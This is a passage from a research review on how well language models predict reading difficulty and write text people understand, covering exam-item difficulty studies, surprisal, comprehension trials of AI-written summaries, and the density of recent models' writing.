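| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

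GPT-4.1 was the best on average at predicting which questions people would find hard. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 in all four question sets, but it was worse at predicting which ones people would get wrong, except on the medical exam. Most models also rated the questions as easier than they were and kept their ratings within a narrow range.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, particularly among the stronger models. A second model's rating may therefore repeat the first one's mistake. On SAT maths, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models still raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it again. On the medical questions, the average got worse almost as soon as a second model was added.

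The models saw the correct answer along with each question, which may have made the task harder. Tullis and Feder's students became worse at judging trivia questions as they learned the answers. Li and colleagues did not test whether hiding the answers would help.

### Models as students

Li and colleagues also had the models sit the exams, to see whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models too. They analysed the answers with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that places people and questions on the same scale:

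> P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a person's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. A computer estimates θ and β by fitting them to a table of right and wrong answers. The table normally holds students' answers, but here it held the models' answers, so β measured how hard each question was for models.

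The result correlated poorly with human difficulty, at 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths. Li and colleagues describe this as worse than the models' explicit ratings, but it is close to the average for those ratings and clearly below only those of the better models. The main reason is that the models correctly answer many questions that students miss, which makes those questions look easy. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were ones that at least 90% of the models got right.

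A role prompt could fix this if it made the models answer like weaker students. Each prompt named the exam and assigned a role, such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency." The roles typically changed the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. On SAT reading, GPT-5 scored 97.6% without a role and 97.8% as a weak student, while GPT-4.1 improved from 88.8% to 91.5%.

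The roles were more useful when the models rated difficulty. No single role helped consistently, but averaging a model's ratings across the role prompts raised GPT-5's correlation with human difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues think the averaging cancelled out random variation and don't see the gain as evidence that the models had simulated students. Comparing these results with the average of repeated runs of a single prompt would show whether the roles contributed anything.

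The ratings were also a poor guide to the models' own mistakes. Between a question it got wrong and one it got right, a model rated the first as harder 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

### Examples and comparisons

The role prompts were only a sentence or two long and contained no examples of real students' mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding such examples, or further training on students' answers, might improve the results.

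In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a different kind of example, sample questions labelled easy, medium or hard, and asked them to label others from a college admission test in reading and writing. They scored the labels with a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Calling a hard question easy counts as a mistake four times as serious as calling it medium.

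Giving the models three examples raised GPT-5's score from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on how the researchers chose the examples, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.58 to about 0.5. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on about a thousand of the questions with their real difficulty, had the best score, 0.63. The test had only 217 questions, so ConvBERT's lead over GPT-4.1 may be luck.

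The newer models tended to underestimate difficulty. GPT-5.4 called 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% of them hard. More reasoning did not correct this in GPT-5, which scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning and between 0.20 and 0.29 with more. In a larger set of questions, telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its agreement score from 0.14 to 0.43 and its rank correlation from 0.38 to 0.50. A role prompt can therefore make a model's ratings less optimistic even if the model still answers nearly every question correctly. But the same role slightly lowered the rank correlation for five of the other six GPT models, so it can't be recommended in general.

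Another approach is to ask a language model which of two questions is harder. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six open models compare questions from the medical licensing exams and a similar exam for physician assistants. They turned the choices into a score for each question with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Rasch model. The chance that a language model calls one question harder than another depends on the difference between their scores.

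Comparing questions in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time in 11 of 12 tests. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, improved from 0.35 to 0.42 on the medical licensing questions and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the others. Each question appeared in about 40 pairs, but 10 to 15 pairs worked nearly as well. The manager could similarly ask a model which of two sentences is more likely to slow down a newcomer, although a method that works for exam questions may not work for sentences in an email.

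Xiong and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 for ordinary ratings. It scored 0.44 on 201 of the 667 medical questions that Li and colleagues had used, while GPT-5 had scored 0.36 on the full set. Newer models may be getting better at this, but with only 201 questions, the true figure could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

### Simulated classrooms

The most favourable results come from *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used 631 maths questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. But when the researchers asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the estimates had almost no relationship to the real percentages.

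They then had the models answer the questions as a class of 300 pupils with different skill levels. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right was a much better guide to its real difficulty. Combining three models from Google's Gemma family gave correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

This method needs a model that makes mistakes. Gemma-2-9B answered 72% of the questions correctly when it wasn't given a role, and its simulated classes matched real ones better than those of Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 92% correctly. However, low ability alone is not enough, because Llama 3.1 8B was also weaker than Llama 3.3 70B and still simulated classes poorly. The results fit those of Li and colleagues, whose stronger models gave too few wrong answers to separate hard questions from easy ones.

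The simulated pupils did not reliably make the same mistakes as real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. On a question with four options, picking a wrong answer at random would match about a third of the time. If the same is true of readers, a simulated group might show that a sentence causes trouble without showing what people take it to mean. The manager would need to know both to fix the sentence.

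Training a model on real student answers helps it predict difficulty more than a role prompt does. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used questions that students answer in their own words, including 49 reading questions with about 85,000 answers. A small Llama model that received only a description of each student's ability predicted the difficulty of the reading questions with a rank correlation of 0.40. After further training on student answers, the same model reached 0.58 on questions it had not seen. On 50 programming exercises, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.36, and to 0.42 when the model was also trained to match its answers to a given level of ability. Both sets contain few questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

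Fine-tuning also has drawbacks. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned a specific mistake began to make it where it did not apply, and became worse at solving problems correctly. They learned the mistake only when the training examples showed the working as well as the wrong answer. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on a real learner's recorded answers and tests it on other answers from the same person. An organisation would need similar records from its own newcomers to build a calibrated simulated reader for its emails, and few organisations will have them.

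### Surprising words

Exam results give one number per question, but a writer needs to know which words cause trouble. For this, researchers often use surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

> surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal, so a model can roughly predict where a reader will slow down without anyone asking it to imagine the reader.

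In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that in several families of language models, the larger models, though better at predicting text, were worse at predicting human reading times. Names were much more predictable to the larger models than to people. Oh and Schuler suggested that these models had memorised so many sequences of words that their predictions no longer resembled a person's. If a politician's full name appears thousands of times in a model's training data, the surname is almost certain once the first name appears, while a reader who has never heard of the politician still has to take it in.

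The mismatch partly depends on where in the model researchers take the prediction from. A language model processes text in layers and normally makes its prediction after the last one, but researchers can also extract a prediction from an earlier layer. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) did this with 12 models and compared the results with eye-tracking records of people reading in English as a second language. Surprisal from earlier layers generally explained reading times better than surprisal from the last layer.

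Hayakawa and Saggion also compared readers who scored in the top and bottom quarters on a vocabulary test. The layers that best explained how long readers first looked at a word tended to be slightly later for those with smaller vocabularies. This held in 10 of the 12 models, but the average shift was only about 2% of a model's depth. Later layers draw on more of the surrounding text, so these readers may have been relying on context sooner to make up for words they did not know well. The difference almost disappeared when all the time spent on a word was counted, including second looks.

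The practical benefit was small. Hayakawa and Saggion first predicted reading times in a new text from each word's length and frequency. Adding surprisal from the best layer reduced the error by about 3% at most. "Net" is a short, common word, so its length and frequency wouldn't suggest that Priya might not understand it here.

### Confusing code and predictable legal language

Surprisal can work well when readers and models find the same things unusual. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) studied short pieces of code that are correct but known to mislead programmers. One example is `int R = 3 + V1++;`, which uses the value of V1 and then increases it by one. A reader can easily assume the increase comes first. A clearer version puts the two steps in separate statements.

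The researchers used recordings of 24 programmers' eye movements and electrical brain activity, taken while they read code in an earlier experiment. They looked for a brain response that tends to follow something unexpected but plausible. They also measured the perplexity of the same code for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The perplexity of a single word fragment is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns it, so it rises and falls with surprisal.

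Perplexity was higher in the confusing versions, especially at the confusing spot itself. Across these spots, the peak in perplexity correlated with the strength of the brain response at 0.47, compared with only 0.05 in the clear versions. Abdelsalam and colleagues found 64% of the known confusing spots by searching for peaks in perplexity.

The search also marked almost as many places in the clear versions as in the confusing ones, 112 versus 115. Some of these may confuse people, because the stronger peaks tended to go with stronger brain responses there too. But away from the spots the researchers already knew about, the evidence for this was too weak to rule out chance. A programmer using the tool would have to check many false alarms.

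The researchers got even this number only after excluding certain kinds of code, including names, which a model can rarely predict when they first appear. Names cause the same problem in ordinary writing. "Priya", "Heron" and "Thursday" are all hard to predict in the manager's email, but only "Heron" would puzzle Priya. If the tool ignored names, it would miss "Heron".

Legal language causes the opposite error. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) describes a tool that colours each word of a text by its surprisal under GPT-2, a model from 2019. In a hard-to-read official letter, the tool rated stock phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" as highly predictable. GPT-2 was trained on so much official writing that it could predict each word from the ones before it, but someone receiving their first letter from a public authority may not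 know which documents the phrase covers or when the time limit ends.

Černý and colleagues argue that a long run of very predictable words can be a sign that readers will struggle, because it often marks a stock phrase that only specialists use. They illustrate this with examples but did not test it with readers. Predictability isn't enough on its own, since everyday phrases are predictable too. They suggest trying simpler models, or prompts that reflect the vocabulary of the intended audience.

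"Net 60" is a formula of this kind. A model trained on thousands of invoices will assign low surprisal to "60" after "net", and Priya may not slow down either if she takes the phrase to mean a discount. You then couldn't detect her mistake from surprisal or her reading time, but you could by asking her how long customers have to pay.

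## Do readers understand what models write for them?

Researchers can also find out whether a model can write for people by asking them what they understood from its text. Many only ask readers how clear or helpful a text seemed. Fewer test comprehension, and the ratings and test scores do not always agree.

### Explanations for different levels of education

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could explain the same thing to people with different amounts of education. It used a version from June 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The researchers collected questions such as "Why do countries have flags?" and had GPT-4 answer 400 of them three times, once each for readers with an elementary school, high school and graduate education. People who did not know the intended reader then judged which level each explanation suited.

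Readers' judgements of GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For 40 of the questions, Joshi and colleagues also gathered explanations from a forum for simple explanations, web pages for the general public, and research papers. Readers' judgements of these matched the intended level 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the web explanations, because the researchers could choose a fitting text from many, while GPT-4 had a single attempt.

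People judged most of GPT-4's explanations suitable for high school, including many it had written for the other two education levels. It wrote longer answers with rarer words for more educated readers, but most of its explanations still scored between high school and college level on readability formulas.

In a second experiment, adults at each education level read explanations of 40 questions. An explanation counted as informative if the reader reported finding a new idea in it and connecting that idea to something they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations did about 20% worse than the ones from the web. The wrong level can't fully explain the gap, because the experiment used only GPT-4 explanations that people had already judged to be at the right level. However, the experiment relied on readers' own reports and didn't test what they had learned.

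### Summaries that readers like

In medicine, readers usually give model-written text good ratings. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had ChatGPT-4o write its own summaries of 18 of these reviews. Eleven laypeople and two Cochrane editors, who were also co-authors of the study, assessed both sets of summaries without knowing who had written them. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the published ones.

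The difference is larger when the original was not written for the public. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which models rewrote the reports that radiologists send to other doctors. Patients and other laypeople rated their understanding of the rewritten reports at 4.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.16 for the originals. But some rewritten reports contained errors that patients have no way of spotting, even if they find the text clear. In the studies that measured errors, the rate was 7.2% overall and 0.9% for errors that could matter clinically.

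Ratings can also change when readability scores hardly do. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 simplified letters from several medical specialties. Fifteen patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 with the simplified letters and 2.61 with the originals, yet four of the five readability formulas showed no significant difference. The simplified letters may have been easier to understand in ways the formulas missed, but confirming that would require a comprehension test.

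### Equal ratings and fewer correct answers

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and test answers from the same people. They used 50 biomedical journal abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each. Four of the prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), a fifth asked for all four, and the sixth asked for none in particular.

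The readers were 150 people with no medical training, recruited online. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and findings. They then rated the summary and, once they could no longer see it, wrote down what they remembered.

Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about the same as the human-written ones, except that GPT-4's "informative" versions scored significantly lower for giving necessary background. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. They remembered about as much from either kind, so only the multiple-choice results support the case for the human summaries. Readability formulas would have wrongly favored GPT-4's summaries, since they scored all of its versions as easier to read.

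Asking GPT-4 for a particular quality made little difference. The summaries that it wrote to be simple even received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

Guo and colleagues then looked at what predicted a good test score. They used 459 of the 1,346 responses, leaving out people who had failed an attention check or worked unusually fast or slowly. All five ratings were related to comprehension. The numbers below show how much higher test scores were when a rating was one standard deviation higher. If the scores ran from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.04 would be four percentage points.

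| Rating | Rise in test score |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.048 |
| Necessary background | 0.045 |
| Coherence | 0.040 |
| Informativeness | 0.039 |
| Simplicity | 0.037 |

The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the order means little. The ratings are also less useful because readers gave them after the test, and someone who had just found the questions easy had a reason to call the summary clear. Readers who gave higher ratings tended to understand more, but the average ratings did not show which kind of summary people understood better.

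Developers often use automatic measures because they cost less than human readers. Of the ten that Guo and colleagues tried, only QAEval was significantly related to comprehension, with a rise of 0.039. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can answer them from the summary. This resembles the routine Mintlify describes, in which a fresh instance answers questions from a document. Two measures of how well the sentences fitted together narrowly missed significance. Perplexity and measures that count the words a summary shares with a human-written one showed no relationship with comprehension.

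The test may have favoured the human summaries. Llama 3 wrote the questions and people checked them, but the method section does not specify which text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human summary, GPT-4 could have lost points for leaving out a detail when it had no indication that the detail would be tested.

A more recent trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), found no difference. It gave 453 adults either three published summaries or three that ChatGPT had helped to write. On a ten-question test, the groups scored 89.0% and 88.9%. Scores this high leave little room for either version to do better. People had also checked ChatGPT's summaries and corrected numerical errors before the trial, so the result applies to AI-assisted summaries that people have carefully edited.

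### Rewriting text meant for experts

In the largest experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025), Google researchers recruited 4,563 people to read short extracts from sources such as medical papers, contracts, tax guidance and English literature. Nobody read about a subject they had studied. Some people saw the original, some saw a version rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and some saw both. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each, which the researchers wrote without seeing the rewritten versions.

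People who read the rewritten text answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for the medical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. When readers could not look back at the text, they did worse with both versions, but the overall difference was still about four points.

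These results are modest for most subjects. Even with the simpler text, readers got more than half the questions wrong. Guidroz and colleagues think some readers hurried because the survey was paid, which would have lowered scores in every group. People trying to understand a contract before signing it might gain more from a rewrite, or might work out the original without one.

Readers' confidence rose in more subjects than their accuracy did. It rose in five of the six, including biology and literature, where no gain in accuracy was reported. A simpler text can therefore make readers surer of their answers without making those answers more accurate.

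The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, was about a lung disease. The original said that the disease involves "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma, diffuse interstitial fibrosis" and several other changes. Gemini kept the terms "emphysema" and "fibrosis", but explained the first as a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs and the second as scarring. It also made a small mistake by writing that the disease is becoming more common. The original called it "increasingly recognized", which suggests that doctors are identifying it more often. The question did not cover this, so a reader could answer it correctly and still be misinformed.

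The trial also gave Gemini a more refined prompt than most users would write, so a manager who types "make this clearer" can't assume the same result. Before the trial, Google's system revised its own prompt over 824 rounds, using other Gemini models to score each rewrite for readability and for lost or distorted information.

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) also reports better comprehension with model-written text, though the evidence is mixed. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to write a short "significance statement" for readers outside their field. For the study, GPT-4 wrote its own versions from the papers' abstracts. In the experiment that tested comprehension, 250 people each read five statements, some by GPT-4 and some by the scientists, and rated GPT-4's about one point clearer on a seven-point scale.

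Each statement came with one multiple-choice question, which Google's Gemini wrote after seeing both versions so that either would contain the answer. Markowitz's statistical model estimated that readers were right about 65% of the time with GPT-4's statements and 60% with the scientists', a difference that could easily be chance. Readers of GPT-4's statements did clearly better when they summarised the research in their own words, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o scoring the summaries for accuracy.

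The two models did not know which version each person had read. Still, GPT-4 might have preferred answers that echoed its own phrasing, and a human marker would have been a useful check. Markowitz also chose the 20 pairs of statements, out of 800, in which GPT-4's words were more common than the scientists' by the widest margin. GPT-4 had simplified the wording most in these pairs, so the average benefit is probably smaller.

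In tests, simplified medical reports have also been easier to understand. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* describes a 2026 survey of 1,815 American adults who read the results of lung scans. Summaries by a language model improved their comprehension, with the strongest benefits among people who rated their own English and health literacy lower. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* describes a randomised trial in which patients understood a simplified report of a brain scan better than the radiologist's version.

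### Asking questions before reading

In all these experiments, the model had to guess what readers needed, whereas *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) let readers tell it. Fifty people without medical training each worked through six Cochrane reviews. For three, they read Cochrane's published summary. For the other three, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract, and a model then used the conversation to write each person a new summary.

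Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 after people used the chatbot and personalised summary, compared with 9.03 after they read the published summary, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse, most of the 13 by one point. Five people's scores fell by more than one point, and Chan and colleagues found that some of their conversations had moved into speculation or away from the review's main findings.

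Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine scales, especially for explaining unfamiliar ideas. But the people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the test. This differs from what Guo and colleagues found, perhaps because a weak relationship is easy to miss in a study of 50 people.

The design makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Everyone read the published summaries first, so they had already taken the same kind of test three times before using the chatbot. Chan and colleagues chose this order because people might learn something from the chatbot that would help them with later summaries. They found that scores didn't rise steadily within either half of the study but jumped when the chatbot was introduced. This is consistent with the chatbot helping readers, but it doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

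Everyone who read a GPT-5.2 summary had first gone over the material in conversation with the chatbot, so the summary itself may have contributed little. Of the 83 people who finished the first of the study's three stages, 33 dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested.

Personalisation also had drawbacks, which Chan and colleagues measured separately on summaries that the participants never read. Five models wrote these summaries with and without information from each person's survey answers. Participants had asked for extra help while reading, such as definitions. GPT-5.2's summaries covered 33% of this help without the survey information and 55% with it.

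However, the share of GPT-5.2's added explanations that could be confirmed from five medical research extracts fell from 64% to 51%. The unconfirmed explanations may still be true, since five extracts can't cover everything a summary might explain. The share of claims based on the abstract itself that were supported fell less, from 98% to 95%.

Chan and colleagues also looked for summaries that reinforced a bias about a protected group. They found none from GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The highest rate was 6.5%, from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when the prompt described the reader through a first-person life story. GPT-5.2 judged the summaries in all these checks, including its own, although medical annotators verified a sample of its decisions.

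### Why the results differ

Five of the experiments gave readers a comprehension test and described the competing text in enough detail to compare them:

| Study | Model-written text | Comparison text | Comprehension with the model's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 summary | Human plain-language summary | Worse on multiple choice |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT summary, checked by people | Published Cochrane summary | The same |
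| Markowitz | GPT-4 summary | Scientists' significance statement | Unclear on multiple choice, better in readers' own summaries |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite | Original text | Better, mostly for medical papers |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 conversation and summary | Published Cochrane summary | Better |

How much models helped readers probably depends a good deal on what the model's text was compared with. Models helped most when the alternative was a medical paper written for specialists. When the alternative was a summary that a person had written for the public, a model's summary did no better unless readers could ask questions first. The *PNAS* statements fall between these two cases, since scientists write them for other scientists.

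The model's source text may also matter. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4 only an abstract, while the writer of the human summary could have used the whole paper. One of the three test questions was why the researchers had done the study, which an abstract may barely mention. Gemini had no such disadvantage in Google's trial, because it rewrote the same passage that the other readers saw.

Guo and colleagues and Markowitz both used GPT-4 but got different results, so the age of the models can't fully explain why findings differ. Newer models may well write better summaries, but showing this would require giving readers old and new models' summaries of the same abstracts with the same test, which none of these experiments did.

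Added background looks like a more promising explanation. For the three questions with the largest gains in Google's trial, the rewritten passages defined terms that the originals left unexplained. Guo and colleagues' readers also scored higher when they thought a summary gave the background they needed. But neither experiment compared the same text with and without definitions.

More explanation does not suit everyone, either. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity, in three experiments with about 200 people each. People who knew little about the topic generally had the best reading experience with the plainest summaries. People who knew more did not benefit in this way and skipped more of the plain summaries, most often the part about a study's limitations. This happened even in the experiment where the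 model was meant to explain difficult details instead of removing them. An email that defines every term might suit Priya, but a colleague from accounts could skim it and miss the instruction about the three exceptions.

A conversation avoids some of this guesswork because readers reveal what they are missing. Even when each prompt included the person's survey answers, GPT-5.2 left out nearly half of the help people had asked for. This fits the finding by Eyal, Steffel and Epley that people understand someone better by talking to them than by imagining their perspective.

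But readers can ask only about the gaps they notice. Priya would probably ask what Heron is. If she thinks "net 60" is a discount, she has no reason to ask about it.

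## Why can text from recent models be hard to follow?

So far the manager has been the one with the background knowledge. That changes if the manager leaves an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself using software tools, to move the Heron accounts overnight. Suppose its morning report begins:

> 37 accounts moved. Lock trio untouched. Invoice date mismatch check still gates cutover.

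The manager knows what Heron is but has never heard of a "lock trio". While working, the agent made up this label for the three customers whose contracts rule out a change of terms. The last sentence would be slow to read even for someone who had watched the agent all night. It means that the agent can't finish the move until it has checked some wrongly dated invoices.

The report doesn't match what the manager knows, and its wording is dense. A definition would make "lock trio" clear, but the last sentence would still be hard to follow. Most research so far is about the wording.

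### Features that make reading harder

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features of language that psychologists have linked to difficult reading. They studied five small open models and nine large, recent ones: four Claude models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All the models chatted with a simulated user and wrote essays on topics set for American school students. The nine large models also fixed bugs in real software projects.

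These are the main features, with examples from the models' replies:

| Feature | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" |
| Long dependencies | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" |
| Relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" |
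| Things doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the example, the reader has to hold "cat" in mind for seven words before reaching "is". With stacked nouns, the reader has to work out which ones go together. For instance, the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" can be misread to mean that a squad helped a dog bite someone.

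These features matter only if a text contains so many that the effort of reading them adds up. None of them is a mistake, and nobody would struggle with "the job you hate".

### Comparisons with people and with translations

Clark and colleagues tested whether models use these features unusually often by comparing their writing with human text. They compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the essays with 2,934 high-scoring student essays. All nine large models used rare word pairs more often than the students did, and more often made things the subject of verbs that normally describe people or animals. Most of the models' chats also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did.

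The human texts are an imperfect match for the model's. Film dialogue doesn't cover topics like buying a house, and the students were in grades 6 to 12, so an adult might also use rarer word pairs than they did. Clark and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it on your calendar", the model could have said the same thing in a more ordinary way.

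In all three settings, nearly all the large models' replies contained more rare word pairs than the translated versions. They also mostly contained more nouns used as verbs, things described as acting like people, and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were less common in the replies, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

The pattern for stacked nouns and long dependencies appeared in the chats and coding sessions but not in the essays. After translation, dependencies in the essays were the same length or slightly longer, and only two models showed a clear change in the number of stacked nouns. Clark and colleagues suggest that long conversations may encourage more compressed writing than a single essay does.

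Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so translating human text might also make these features rarer. But translation had much less effect on text from the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo, another small open model, so the translation program probably didn't cause the whole difference.

Newer models do not always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

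### Training that rewards short answers

Models first learn from text that people wrote, and people usually write to be understood. Developers then train them on mathematics, code and other problems where a program can check the answer. A model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not a person could follow it. Long answers also take more computing time and space in the context. Clark and colleagues propose that these conditions lead models to pack more information into fewer words, and that the habit carries over into what they write for people.

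They tested part of this idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model received descriptions of events, such as one in which "he" mails "a book" to "the kids", and turned each into a sentence. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were both correct, but the second is one word fragment longer. The score for each sentence was:

> reward = correct − λ × length

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct sentence in the required format and 0 otherwise, length is the number of word fragments, and λ is the penalty per fragment. With λ = 0.03, the shorter sentence about the book scores 0.03 more than the longer one. Both sentences score 1 for correctness, so this small difference makes the training favour the shorter one.

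Half the runs also penalised the model for departing from its original habits. The strength of this restraint is β. In theory, if the two sentences are equally correct, training changes the odds of the shorter one as follows:

> new odds = old odds × e^(λ × fragments saved ÷ β)

Suppose the model originally chose each sentence half the time, so the odds of choosing the shorter one were 1. With β = 0.04 and λ = 0.01, saving one fragment raises those odds to about 1.28, and the model should choose the shorter sentence 56% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise to about 12, and it should choose the shorter sentence 92% of the time.

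Without the restraint, even the smallest length penalty made the model choose the shorter form almost every time, leaving out an optional "that" in over 98% of cases. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. With the restraint, the model's preference for short forms grew more gradually as the penalty increased.

The habit also spread to some phrases that were not in the training. For example, the model became more likely to write "sure the door was locked" than "sure that the door was locked". But it hardly spread to less similar choices. Clark and colleagues tested four of these, and only one changed. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", but only in runs without the restraint.

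The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone asking for terse writing, but not that this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6. The experiment also didn't test whether a length penalty produces stacked nouns or odd metaphors, which seem more likely to confuse a reader than a missing "that".

The Olmo models provide some evidence from real training because their developers released versions from several stages. Clark and colleagues found that Olmo's text differed more from its translation in the version trained to follow instructions than in the basic version, and still more in the version trained to reason. This fits their explanation, but the stages differ in many ways besides any pressure to be brief.

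The study also did not test any readers. It counted features that have made other texts harder to read. The comprehension trials mostly used older models, and they often found that people understood a model's text at least as well as the text it was compared with.

### Predicted reading times and short summaries

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated how much longer model-written text takes to read. They trained a program on records of people's eye movements to predict the time a reader would spend on each word. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models Clark and colleagues studied, rewrite 496 news articles without adding or leaving out facts. These are the averages:

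| | Original | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Predicted time per word (milliseconds) | 229.9 | 233.4 |
| Predicted time for the whole article (seconds) | 117.1 | 115.6 |

Each word took slightly longer to read in the rewrites, which used longer and less common words, but the articles were shorter, so total reading time fell by about a second and a half. Time per word tended to increase most in the rewrites that cut the most words. This is consistent with shortening making a text denser, but the effect was tiny.

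The prediction program was typically wrong by about 15 milliseconds per word when tested on new texts, over four times the difference found here. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out over 496 articles, but the program was trained only on data from people reading human-written text, so its predictions could be wrong in the same way for all the rewrites. Reading time also doesn't show whether someone understood the article.

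The words in the rewrites were also easier to predict from context than those in the originals, with surprisal 6.5% lower on average. This can be consistent with the finding about rare word pairs, because two words that seldom appear together can still be predictable from the rest of the paragraph. The tasks were also very different, since a model rewriting a news article starts from text that a journalist has already made clear.

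In *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025), language models' summaries of research papers scored as considerably harder to read on the Flesch-Kincaid formula than both researchers' summaries and the original abstracts. Lyu and Ke collected about 35,600 very short summaries that researchers had written of other people's papers, usually in a single sentence. Five open models then summarised the same papers from their abstracts. The researchers' summaries had an average grade of 15.3 and the abstracts 16.2, while the models' averages ranged from 18.1 for Llama 4 to 23.8 for gpt-oss.

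This is partly because the models wrote longer sentences, averaging 25 to 38 words compared with the researchers' 22, and kept more of the abstracts' vocabulary. Lyu and Ke suggest, without having tested it, that the researchers chose plainer words with their readers in mind. They also did not ask anyone to read the summaries. The instructions probably matter too, since Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4's plain-language summaries scored as easier to read than human ones.

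### Labels from work the reader never saw

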